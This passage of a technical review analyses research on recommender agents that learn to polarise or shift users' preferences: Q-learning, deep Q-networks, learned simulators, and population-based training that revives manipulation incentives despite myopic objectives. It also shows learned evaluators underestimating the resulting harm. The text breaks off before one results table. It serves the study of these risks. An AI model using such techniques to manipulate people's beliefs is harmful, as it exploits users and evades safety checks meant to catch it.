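Evans and Kasirzadeh also compared the agent's reward with that of a crude baseline, which picks sources at random for ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has earned the most clicks per post. The baseline earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because every training run produced the polarising policy, even though a policy not designed to polarise would have done about as well. But the baseline also polarises people, because its ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which raise a partisan reader's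 later click probability by about a fifth. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a recommender would do if it left readers' preferences alone.

### How well hidden were the preferences?

The agent never observes θ, but the six counts nearly reveal it. A reader's current preferences depend on their original type and on how much the agent has polarised them. Polarisation depends only on how many opposing posts the reader has seen, which is one of the counts. After ten such posts, the reader's click probability rises by a factor of about 1.7. If the simulator draws a new random factor each time, the randomness typically changes this by only about 8%.

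So the agent mainly has to infer the reader's type, and it gets strong evidence about that. Each left-wing post shown to a strong-left reader supplies, on average, 0.31 nats of evidence that the reader is strong-left rather than strong-right. That is eleven times as much as a provocative item supplied in the last section's worked example, where the trait was also much rarer. Four posts raise the odds from even to about 3.5 to 1, and eight raise them to about 12 to 1. The agent doesn't need to tell strong readers from moderate ones, since it treats them much the same way.

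The counts leave out the order of events. Suppose the agent has shown a left-wing reader eight left-wing posts and eight right-wing posts, and the reader clicked three of the left-wing ones. If the left-wing posts came first, the reader is slightly more likely to be strong-left than moderate-left. If they came after the right-wing posts, both types would have been keener to click, so three clicks out of eight make the reader more than twice as likely to be moderate-left as strong-left. The table has to store the same values for both histories. This is a small departure from full observability, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that Q-learning handles small departures well.

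Susceptibility was even less hidden, because the polarisation factor has the same average for every left-wing and right-wing reader. An agent with access to a reader's political leaning therefore also has the information it needs to influence them. *RecSim NG* (2021), a simulator, is more realistic in this respect because it gives each simulated user a separate hidden sensitivity, which governs how much their satisfaction changes after each interaction. Its test tries to estimate this sensitivity from behaviour, but treats satisfaction itself as observable.

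Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested their policy on four types of reader absent from the training set, and found the same three phases. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because the table has no entries for individual users. A new reader who produces the same set of counts as a training reader gets the same recommendation. The agent has to choose at about 1.6 million possible sets of counts, which is few enough to store. With ten sources instead of three, there would be about 28 trillion.

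### When noise hides the better action

Consider again a strong-left reader whose type the agent knows. If it shows one left-wing post before it starts to polarise the reader, it loses only about 0.28 clicks out of 14.6. This loss is the action advantage, the gap in long-term reward between the best action and the second best. Mladenov and colleagues write it as

A(b) = V*(b) − Q*(b, a₂),

where b is the state estimate, V* is the value of acting optimally and a₂ is the second-best action. If the learner's errors in estimating the two values differ by more than A(b), it can choose the wrong action.

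They illustrate the problem with a model of user satisfaction that has two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction over time, and "Kale" does the opposite. A number p keeps a running score of the recommendations so far, and satisfaction s depends on p. With the parameters from their experiments:

- p becomes 0.9p + 1 after Kale and 0.9p − 1 after Choc.
- s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p)), which lies between 0 and 1.
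- Engagement is random, with a mean of 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale and a standard deviation of 0.5.

When p is 0, satisfaction is 0.5, and Choc earns 4 on average while Kale earns 1. But a recommender that always shows Choc drives satisfaction down to 0.08 and ends up earning 0.6 per item. One that always shows Kale earns about 1.8, and a steady mix with about a third Choc earns roughly 2.8. The best policy shows Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high. Planning ahead in this model leaves users more satisfied than maximizing the next click does, so the model does not represent harmful manipulation. It is still relevant because a learner that manipulated users would also have to detect a small delayed effect on a state it cannot see.

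The effect is hard to detect because the immediate gain and the later loss nearly cancel. At a satisfaction of about 0.68, replacing one Kale item with Choc immediately gains about 4.1 units of engagement, then loses about 4.1 units over the following items with a discount factor of 0.99. Both are small compared with the long-run total of around 280. Mladenov and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning ten times on this model, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the satisfaction level the learner observed. At all but the highest satisfaction levels, the learned values of Choc and Kale were practically indistinguishable, and the resulting policies were very poor.

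*Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) gives a similar example from outside recommendation, in which an agent moves between rooms. When the table's entries depended only on what the agent observed, the values of the four possible moves in one room ranged from 23.3 to 24.8, and the best two differed by 0.07. Once the entries also depended on a state learned from the history, the best move in one such state had a value of 97.3, 3.5 more than the next best.

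To say when state-estimation error will matter, Mladenov and colleagues define a signal-to-noise ratio. It uses the error ε of the learner's summary of the history, from the last section, and the largest reward per step, r_max. These give a threshold of 2ε · r_max / (1 − γ)², below which the error could hide an advantage in the worst case. The ratio is

(largest advantage in any state) / (largest advantage that does not exceed the threshold) − 1.

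The ratio is infinite by convention if every advantage exceeds the threshold, and zero if none does. In the first case, the error cannot change the learned policy. For ε = 0.001 and a reward of 1 per click, the threshold is 0.2 clicks at γ = 0.9 and 20 clicks at γ = 0.99. Few single recommendations could be worth 20 clicks more than the alternative, so over long horizons this test can rarely rule out harm from estimation error.

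The noisy experiment was harder than it needed to be, though, because the learner received one noisy reading of satisfaction at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. p depends only on what the recommender has shown, and after 40 items the contribution of its starting value has shrunk to 1.5% of its original size. A recommender that knew the equations and kept a record of its own choices could therefore calculate satisfaction without observing the user at all. The agent in the political simulation had such a record in its counts, which may help explain why it succeeded.

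No list would be enough for real people, because their satisfaction also depends on things like a bad day at work, and some people react more strongly than others. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, a 2025 paper on route recommendations, studies the setting least like this.

That paper assumes a recommender that knows exactly what its simulated drivers have learned so far and steers what they learn next. It acknowledges that a recommender is unlikely to have such complete knowledge in practice, and also tests a version with added noise.

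### Holding a recommendation fixed

Mladenov and colleagues address small advantages by making the learner repeat each choice several times, which they call advantage amplification. If Choc is currently slightly worse than Kale, five Choc items in a row are worse by about five times as much, so the difference is easier to detect through the noise.

The method works if the hidden state changes slowly. Let L be the most an action's value can change from one step to the next. A policy that holds each action for k steps loses at most 2kL / (1 − γ) compared with the best policy that can switch at any time. The theorem guarantees much less amplification than the intuition suggests. With k = 5 and γ = 0.99, it guarantees a larger advantage only in states where the original advantage is more than about 260 times L.

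The method still did well in simulation. Mladenov and colleagues divided satisfaction into 50 levels and trained ten policies for each setting, using 30,000 random recommendations per run. Holding actions fixed for several steps nearly doubled performance at γ = 0.99. Giving the learner an artificial penalty for each switch produced smaller gains, and they note in the extended version of the paper that too high a penalty was worse than none.

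They suspect that repetition also helps by producing better training data, and the equations support this. When the learner picks each item at random, Choc and Kale mostly cancel out, and satisfaction usually stays between about 0.36 and 0.64. With random blocks of five, the typical range at the end of a block is about 0.22 to 0.78, so the training data covers much more of the effect that recommendations can have.

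The same method would work for a system that exploits users. One alarming clip may change someone's later watching too little to measure, but a week of alarming clips may have a measurable effect. A platform that tests a new ranking rule on a group of users for a month is already comparing long blocks of recommendations, even if none of its algorithms plan ahead.

### Shifting opinions without planning

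A recommender can also change people's opinions without any incentive to do so. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and a news service whose articles each take a position z of either −1 or +1. After each headline the opinion becomes

x′ = w₀x₀ + w₁x + w₂z,

where x₀ is the reader's initial opinion and the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability (1 + xz)/2, so agreement makes a click more likely. Headlines affect the opinion even if the reader doesn't click.

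The recommender counts the clicks and recommendations for each position. With probability 1 − η, it shows the position with the higher click rate so far, and with probability η it shows the other one. It does not estimate x, model how x changes, or plan.

Most simulated readers nevertheless ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with. Compared with a feed that picks positions at random, the recommender shifts the long-run average opinion up or down by

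(1 − 2η) · w₂ / (w₀ + w₂).

With w₀ = 0.2, w₁ = 0.7, w₂ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the shift is 0.30. A neutral reader ends up around +0.30 or −0.30 with equal probability, depending on which side the early clicks happen to favour, and the click rate rises from 50% to 63.5%. A reader who starts at +0.33 usually drifts towards +0.52, but can end up at about −0.08 if early clicks happen to favour the other side. The recommender then gets fewer clicks, so an agent that planned ahead would try to avoid that outcome.

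More randomness reduces both the shift and the number of clicks. For a neutral reader, the gain in click rate is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift removes three quarters of the gain. Rossi and colleagues point out that they model a single reader with no friends or other sources of news, and that real recommenders also learn from other users.

By Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition, this recommender does not exploit user tampering. It would follow the same rule if headlines had no effect on opinions, so π and π′ never differ. A platform could therefore pass a test for tampering and still make its users' opinions more extreme. Giving up long-term planning would remove the incentive in the causal diagram without preventing this kind of drift.

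The two simulations also make opposite assumptions about how people react to what they see. Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated readers become more partisan when they see opposing posts, while Rossi and colleagues' move towards whatever they are shown. The polarising agent shows right-wing posts to left-wing readers, which would move Rossi and colleagues' readers to the right instead of making them more left-wing. Neither simulation is evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

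### Why Evans and Kasirzadeh used a table

Large recommenders cannot use tables, and Evans and Kasirzadeh say that deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, would be more practical at industrial scale. They used a table because tabular Q-learning provably converges towards the optimal policy. A neural network might have learned a good, safe policy even though a better one that exploited tampering was available, and the experiment would then not have shown that the better policy existed.

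The standard guarantee requires the agent to observe the full state, and the six counts don't capture all of it. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, prove that Q-learning still converges under mild conditions when the table's entries depend on a limited window of recent observations and actions. It converges to the best policy for an approximate model of the problem. That policy is close to the true optimum if a wrong initial estimate of the hidden state soon stops mattering as observations come in. Their theorems concern a process that continues indefinitely, so they don't directly cover 30-post sessions that each start with a new reader. The better evidence in this case is that repeated training runs reached the same policy.

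A table was a sensible choice for testing whether the incentive was strong enough for a learner to act on. The agent discovered a polarising strategy from clicks alone, without a concept of polarisation or direct access to anyone's preferences. But the simulation had three sources and five types of reader, and the effect worked the same way on every partisan. Because Evans and Kasirzadeh picked the method most likely to find the strategy, we cannot infer from their result how often a neural network would find it.

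## Why replacing the table with a neural network could help or hinder exploitation

Evans and Kasirzadeh could fill their table because their simulation had only three news sources. Each state consists of six counts, which record how many posts from each source the user has clicked and not clicked so far. A 30-post session has C(36, 6) = 1,947,792 possible states, including the end-of-session states in which the agent has nothing left to choose. With ten sources there would be twenty counts and C(50, 20) states, or about 4.7 × 10¹³. Even without the end states, a table with one value for each of ten actions in each state would need about 280 trillion cells. A session visits 30 cells, so a billion people would each have to complete about 9,400 sessions to try every cell once, even if no two sessions ever visited the same cell.

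A large platform therefore has to use function approximation. This makes some parts of exploitation easier and others harder, depending on how common the hidden trait is, how quickly exploiting it brings a reward and what data the platform has.

### Pooling evidence across users

In a simple form of function approximation, the estimated value of showing item a to a user with embedding h is Q(h, a) = wₐ·h, where all users share the weights wₐ. Suppose this user's response is better than the estimate by δ. Learning adds αδh to the weights, where α is a small step size, which changes the estimate for another user with embedding h′ by αδ(h·h′). If both embeddings have length 1 and their dot product is 0.9, the second user's estimate changes 90% as much as the first user's, even though the system may never have shown the second user that item. In a table, the second user's estimate would not change.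 Neural networks share updates similarly, but training also changes which users count as similar.

Sharing data across readers helps because each reader supplies so little evidence. In the political simulation, one opposing post raises a strong partisan's later click probability from 0.40 to about 0.42. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a learner needs about 4,000 later responses from readers who saw the post and 4,000 from readers who didn't. No reader supplies that many in a 30-post session, but 8,000 readers can supply one response each.

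Mladenov and colleagues note that recommenders already predict users' responses from fairly coarse features rather than from their identity, and warn that averages can hide differences between individuals. A recommender needs only an average to exploit a reaction that most people share, and the resulting policy can work on people it wasn't trained on. For example, a deep Q-network that Sparr rewarded for clicks on extreme content shifted the beliefs of 1,000 simulated test users.

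Pooling works if users with similar embeddings react similarly to the recommendation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how sharing parameters speeds up learning for similar states but also lets updates for one state interfere with the estimates for others. If the second user in the example reacts in the opposite way to the first, each update from the first user makes the second user's estimate worse.

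### Learning a summary of the history

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose their six counts by hand. A recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers after each event, can learn its own summary from the raw log, as can an attention model, which compares events across the whole sequence. Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-values and measured how much information the networks' internal numbers carried about the exact Bayesian state estimate. During training, this information increased for hidden variables that mattered to the best policy and decreased for those that didn't. If the same happens in recommenders, a network trained on long-term clicks should learn to track susceptibility where it affects clicks, and retain less information about feelings that don't affect them.

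The memory can be very simple. For a lasting trait, the log-odds of susceptibility are a running sum, to which each reaction adds a fixed amount. A linear recurrent memory can compute this sum exactly, since it multiplies its old contents by a fixed matrix and adds a term for the latest event. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a memory can reproduce the Bayesian estimate whenever the hidden state changes deterministically, including when it never changes. If the state also makes random jumps with a small probability of order ε, a linear memory that gradually discounts old evidence can still identify it, with an error rate that shrinks like ε log(1/ε). The exact Bayes filter does no better asymptotically. These guarantees are more useful for a taste that changes once a year than for a mood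 that changes every few dozen items. They also show only that a suitable memory exists, and a recommender would still have to learn the right parameters.

It may not have to learn many of them. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their networks at its random starting values and trained only the other layers. The frozen networks recalled information over hundreds of steps and nearly matched fully trained ones on most tasks. However, they cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks. This matters because the click-threshold rule and the polarising policy in the last two sections both depend on counts.

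### When different users look the same

State aliasing occurs when a system's internal state is the same for situations that call for different actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives three possible causes: the observations are insufficient, the model loses important information through compression, or it combines the history incorrectly. In a recommender, two users might have identical logs, or the network might turn different logs into the same embedding.

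Return to the example in which exploiting a susceptible user gains 10 clicks and trying it on anyone else loses 0.5. If two such users have the same embedding, the system has to make the same prediction for both. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) includes a proof that, in the worst case, any such prediction must be wrong by at least half the gap, which here is 5.25 clicks. A system that predicts the average for a merged group will behave as follows:

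| Susceptible users in the merged group | Average effect of exploitation | What a click-maximising system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −0.29 clicks | leaves everyone alone |
| 5% | +0.03 clicks | targets everyone |
| 20% | +1.60 clicks | targets everyone |

Aliasing protects people with a rare trait, but if the trait is more common, it exposes people in the group who don't have the trait to the same treatment as those who do.

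Two users' embeddings of 1,152 numbers will seldom be identical, but users with nearly identical embeddings will get nearly the same recommendations if the ranker's output changes only gradually with the embedding. Training will separate susceptible users from the rest only if doing so noticeably improves the training objective. If 2% of users are susceptible and the effect on clicks differs by 10.5 between the two groups, merging them adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 10.5², or about 2.2, to the mean squared error of the predicted effect. This is only about 2% of the total error if users' click totals also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10. The incentive may be weaker still for a model trained to predict ordinary viewing, because the two groups may behave alike until someone tries to exploit them.

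Experiments with contextual bandits show how much the choice of user representation can matter. A contextual bandit picks items using features of the user and learns from the immediate reward, without planning ahead. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics*, Li and Stoltz point out that the standard linear version assumes these features contain everything relevant to the reward, which is too optimistic when part of the state is hidden.

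Pires, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *The Bandit’s Blind Spot*, compared representations on six public datasets covering shopping, films and web bookmarks. They used two methods, ALS and BPR, to learn a vector for every user and item from the first half of each log. They then represented each user in one of three ways: by the fixed user vector, by the average vector of all the items the user had consumed, or by the vectors of the most recent items joined in order. Three linear bandit algorithms used these representations to rank items in the second half of the log. The score, NDCG@20, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the item a user really chose appears nearer the top of a list of 20. With ALS vectors and the LinTS algorithm, the results were:

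| Dataset | Fixed user vector | Average of items | Recent items in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Amazon Books | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| BestBuy | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Delicious | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| MovieLens-100k | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| MovieLens-25M | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Across all the experiments, the fixed user vector did significantly worse than either alternative, and the two alternatives did not differ significantly from each other. Changing the algorithm usually mattered much less. The largest ratio that Pires and colleagues report, 47 to 1, is less impressive than it sounds because it compares BPR with ALS on MovieLens-100k in a setting where the ALS score was almost zero. Switching algorithms alone raised that score ninefold.

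The scores measure how well the bandits predicted choices in old logs, so they don't directly measure influence on users. But the fixed vector is an example of aliasing, because it is computed once and is therefore the same for Mira tonight as for Mira last month. If a neural recommender fails to exploit a passing mood, the cause may be the features it receives, in which case a better learning algorithm would not help.

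### Small advantages and large errors

In the political simulation, the better option has an advantage of 0.28 clicks, so underestimating it by 1% and overestimating the other by 1% is enough to make a learner choose wrongly. A table can make such errors very small if each cell gets enough visits, but a network may not, because its parameters have to fit all users at once.

A wrong choice loses little when the advantage is small, so this obstacle is weaker than it first appears. If every advantage is either tiny or larger than the error, the learner will make mistakes only where they hardly matter. The obstacle is serious when many advantages are slightly smaller than the error, because the losses add up over a long horizon.

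A system can also avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. Showing a strong partisan ten opposing posts and then twenty agreeable ones gains about 2.6 clicks over showing only agreeable posts. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about eight sessions of each kind, compared with more than 500 of each for the 0.28-click difference. Policy-gradient methods can benefit from the larger difference if their random trials include some polarising sessions.

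### Learning from its own estimates

Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target that includes another of its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Baird showed in 1995 that this can fail badly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that estimates can grow without limit when bootstrapping is combined with both function approximation and off-policy data, meaning data from a policy other than the one being learned. Any two of the three are safe together.

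*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states, which here can stand for a user's first session and all later sessions. Every reward is zero, so the true values are zero too. Suppose the model estimates the value of a first session as θ and that of a later session as 2θ, so that θ = 0 would be exactly right. If γ = 0.99 and θ is 1, the target for a first session is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This is higher than the estimate of 1, so the update raises θ, which also raises the target. Updates from later sessions lower θ only slightly, because their target of 1.98 is close to their estimate of 2. If more than about 4% of the updates come from first sessions, θ will grow indefinitely.

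*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-learning combines all three ingredients. This combination does not guarantee failure, and there are remedies. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of Q-learning with linear function approximation, which uses a separate copy of the model to compute targets and limits the size of the estimates. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) considers problems with hidden states, where Q-learning with linear approximation can fail to converge in general. It does converge under suitable conditions if the features sort histories into separate bins, as a coarse table would. Rankers that only predict the next click or watch avoid this kind of instability because they learn from what users did, not from their own estimates.

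Bootstrapping can also lead a stable learner to a poor policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem in which an agent has to keep one quantity near zero while a second quantity, which it never observes, keeps pushing on the first. The best policy that reacts only to the current observation incurs a penalty 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. The average update of a standard learner that looks one step ahead settles at a policy whose penalty is 35% higher than that best policy's. The learner could have represented the correct values exactly, but it attributes the effects of the hidden quantity to the visible one and overreacts.

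Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem. Some received only the current observation, and others received the last 32, which contain the information needed to estimate the hidden quantity. The extra observations made little difference, but using more real outcomes before relying on an estimate for the rest helped. With a lookahead of about 10 steps, both kinds of network had a typical cost of about 0.32. With about 80 steps, the cost was about 0.23, close to the 0.22 of the best memoryless policy.

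The exact analysis suggests that the lookahead must be roughly two to three times as long as the hidden quantity takes to change. If recommenders behaved similarly, exploiting a state that lasts a month would require learning from two or three months of real outcomes. This extrapolation from one small control problem is speculative, and an earlier implementation by Gözel did benefit from extra observations.

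### Sequences missing from the log

If a platform trains only on its logs, they may not contain the sequence of posts that would make exploitation worthwhile. Suppose its current policy shows partisan readers an opposing post 5% of the time. The chance of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion, so a log of a billion sessions would almost certainly contain no such run. If the policy instead chose among three sources at random, about 17,000 of the billion sessions would start with ten opposing posts.

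A network can partly fill this gap by extrapolating. If it has data on many sessions with one or two opposing posts, it might predict the effect of ten. In the simulation, this would work until the click probability reached its cap of 0.75, which would never appear in data from short runs. Real people might also get annoyed and leave. Mladenov and colleagues warn that values estimated from offline data can be wrong because a new policy changes users' hidden states in ways the old data do not reflect.

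Random experiments reduce the need to extrapolate. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, study a problem in which actions change a hidden state that affects later rewards. Their algorithm starts with random actions to estimate these delayed effects, then commits to a plan. Pinterest also collects data under a random policy, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026). It uses this data to choose how much weight its ranker gives to different goals on each request. But shifting someone's opinions or habits may take a long run of the same choice, which will be rare if a system randomises every request independently.

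### Payoffs beyond the horizon

The Pinterest system uses user embeddings, recent actions and context, but its engineers set γ to 0 and do not model how the user's state changes. The system could still exploit a mood that shows up in those inputs, but it has no incentive to create a mood in order to benefit from it later.

In the political simulation, showing the first opposing post reduces immediate clicks by 0.3 and raises every later click probability by about 0.022. If sessions went on indefinitely, the discounted gain would be 0.022 × γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds the loss only when γ is above about 0.93. A learner with γ = 0.9 would therefore not benefit from polarising users.

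Real effects may take much longer to appear. Mladenov and colleagues cite evidence that changes in the number and quality of ads alter how likely people are to click over several months. The average VK user sees 22 items a day, or about 2,000 in three months. With γ = 0.99, a click 2,000 items from now counts for about two billionths of a click today. With γ = 0.999, it counts for about an eighth, but a longer horizon also makes values harder to estimate. A company's own retraining and tuning could still favour delayed effects.

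### What later evidence could show

The most direct test would train a table and a network on the same simulated users. The table should do well when there are few possible histories, and the network should overtake it as the number of sources grows. If susceptibility is rare and barely affects ordinary clicks, the network should often miss it. The arguments above also lead to more specific predictions:

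- A network trained on one group of simulated users should be able to exploit new users from the same population. It should do much worse on users who have the same initial tastes but whose opinions move in the opposite direction.
- Probes should find common, lasting traits in embeddings more easily than moods. They should find susceptibility only to the extent that it goes along with something that helps to predict behaviour.
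- Lengthening the lookahead should increase exploitation of slow-changing states, and may do so more than adding memory.
- With equal amounts of data, learners that can experiment on users should find more delayed exploits than learners trained only on ordinary logs.
- Deployed systems that optimise immediate engagement should mostly favour content that works quickly on many people. They should rarely give up clicks for long periods to change a user first, as the polarising agent did.

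## Simulated users and neural-network learners

Several research groups have trained neural networks on simulated users whose tastes or opinions change in response to what they see. None also trained a tabular learner on the same users, so their results can't show which kind of learner exploits people more easily. They do show which parts of the task a network can do and how much help it was given.

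### Recovering preferences from choices

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a platform could predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before launching it. In their simulation, every item is a point on a circle, and so is every user's current preference. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle θ between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the user sees a feed containing a mixture of items and has to choose one. The probability of choosing item x is

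P(x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) · e^(β cos θ),

where β measures how closely the user's choices follow their preference.

The simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long, and contained only feeds and choices. A small transformer trained on 7,500 of them output a probability distribution over the user's next preference. The training procedure used the choice formula to convert this distribution into a probability for each item, then adjusted the network to make the item the user chose more probable. The data didn't include preferences, but better estimates of them generally gave better predictions of choices.

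For comparison, Carroll and colleagues used the simulation's true equations to compute the exact Bayesian estimate, which is the best any method could do. On the other 2,500 histories, the network estimated preferences about as accurately as this benchmark. It still did so when they gave it a choice formula with moderately wrong values of β, although larger errors made its estimates worse. It also predicted how average preferences would drift under a feed that always mixes all content equally. The recommenders that produced the data behaved somewhat differently from this feed, although the one behind half of the histories chose the equal mix 80% of the time.

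Estimating a real user's preferences would be harder. A choice in this simulation is a direction on the circle that points roughly towards the user's preference, so it carries far more information than a click or a skip. The network also had the formula for how the simulated users choose. Carroll and colleagues think that inferring preferences would be too difficult without some assumption about how users choose. They also acknowledge that different estimates of a user's preferences can imply the same choices. They suggest that engineers could compare candidate formulas by how well they predict real choices, which would rule out some of the wrong ones.

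### Planning ahead moved preferences further

The simulated users have a built-in weakness because β varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Given a feed with equal amounts of everything, a user at 80° chooses items with an average engagement of about 0.45, while a user at 270° chooses less randomly and averages about 0.86. All users start near 130°, and with this feed most drift to the closer peak at 80°. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement should instead move them to the peak at 270°.

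Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders that chose among six feeds, each centred on a different part of the circle. They used a policy-gradient method with γ = 0 for a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, and γ = 0.99 for one that plans ahead. Some of the planners also received a penalty for changing preferences. With the true user dynamics, the average totals per session were:

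| Recommender | Engagement | Fit to initial preferences | Fit to preferences under the equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning, trained on the users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, trained in the learned simulator | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Planning with a penalty, trained on the users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Planning with a penalty, trained in the learned simulator | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

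The last two columns score users' chosen items by preferences other than their current ones. One uses their initial preferences, and the other uses the preferences they would have developed if they had seen the equal mixture throughout.

Planning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but its fit to initial preferences was close to zero, so the items users chose were on average no closer to their original tastes than random items would have been. The myopic recommender had no incentive to change users' preferences, yet its fit was also far below the penalised planner's 6.21. Much of the preference shift in this simulation therefore doesn't depend on planning. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% relative to unrestricted planning, which left it about 8% below the myopic recommender's.

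These results show that one network can estimate a user's hidden state and another can exploit a good estimate, but not that a single network can do both from choices alone. Carroll and colleagues gave the policy network the current feed, the user's last choice and the exact Bayesian estimates of the user's initial and current preferences. They did this to speed up training, and point out that it doesn't change which policy is best. The estimates do, however, make that policy easier to find.

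### Training in a learned simulator

A platform may not want to let an untrained policy experiment on its users, because this could be costly and harmful. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a planner in a simulator made from the transformer, which predicted users' choices and how their preferences would change. They then tested this planner on the original users. Because of errors in the simulator, it got only about two fifths of the extra engagement that planning could provide, but it still moved users further from their initial preferences than the planner trained on the users did.

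The transformer also underestimated the harm that both planners would do:

| Planner | Score | True value | Transformer's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the users | Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| | Fit to initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| | Fit to preferences under the equal mixture | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Trained in the simulator | Engagement | 6.40 | 6.49 |
| | Fit to initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 |
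| | Fit to preferences under the equal mixture | −1.83 | 1.48 |

For the last score, the estimates had the wrong sign. They still ranked the penalised planners above the unpenalised ones, which is what Carroll and colleagues most wanted from them. But a platform that used the estimates to decide whether a recommender was safe in absolute terms could have approved one it should have rejected.

The first planner's engagement was also much higher than the transformer predicted. The prediction of 5.58 was lower than the myopic recommender's actual engagement, so an engineer comparing these numbers would have had no reason to deploy the policy that produced the most engagement. The prediction was probably too low because the data contained almost no sustained attempts to move anyone. In half of the histories, the recommender picked a feed at random at every step, from feeds centred on 36 directions.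 The chance that all ten feeds in such a history were centred within 30° of the stronger peak was about one in 13 million. The other half mostly used the equal mixture. The transformer therefore had to extrapolate to runs of feeds that were missing from its training data, as a network trained on a platform's logs would.

### Selection among short-sighted models

Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to change users now for later reward. However, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that the incentive can return through the process that selects among trained models. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, if engineers score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score higher by improving its predictions, making its users more predictable,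 or driving away the unpredictable ones.

In their simplest test, which has no users, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected error on the second number and removes σ², the first number's usual variance, from the next expected error on the first. This lowers the total loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

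Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several copies of the learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. If one copy's second prediction drifts above 0.5, that copy gets an easier task, scores better and is duplicated. This selection step could produce high rates of failure, even though no copy contained any representation of how its predictions affected the next step.

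They also had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, since cooperating only helps it in the next round. Q-learning sometimes failed this test as well, so setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour even without a population of competing models.

Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated recommender. For the same level of performance, it also caused larger changes in who used the service. They stress that they designed the environment so that recommendations would change users. Their finding is that the selection in population-based training increased these changes, even though the objective stayed the same.

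When a company routinely retrains and tunes its recommender, it applies the same selection more slowly and to far fewer versions. Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner changes its users, another learner gets the benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. By contrast, a trial that keeps each group of users with one version of a ranker for a month lets each version benefit from any changes it has caused in its own users.

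### A deep Q-network and political beliefs

Sparr took the idea for his experiment from Evans and Kasirzadeh's polarising agent and used a deep Q-network instead of a table. He also changed how readers behave, so the experiment is not a replication.

Each reader has a hidden political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and posts come in seven categories from far left to far right. A post less than 1 away from the reader's belief moves the belief toward it, while a more distant post moves the belief away. These effects start at zero for a new reader and grow with each click, which crudely models trust in the platform. Readers are more likely to click on posts close to their own belief, and they may leave if they see too many posts that don't interest them. The network receives the last 100 recommendations and whether the reader clicked on each.

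Sparr trained the network with three different rewards and compared it with random choice and a hand-written rule. The rule tries out categories for 25 posts, favouring those that get more clicks, and then always shows the category with the highest click rate. On the same 1,000 test readers, the results were:

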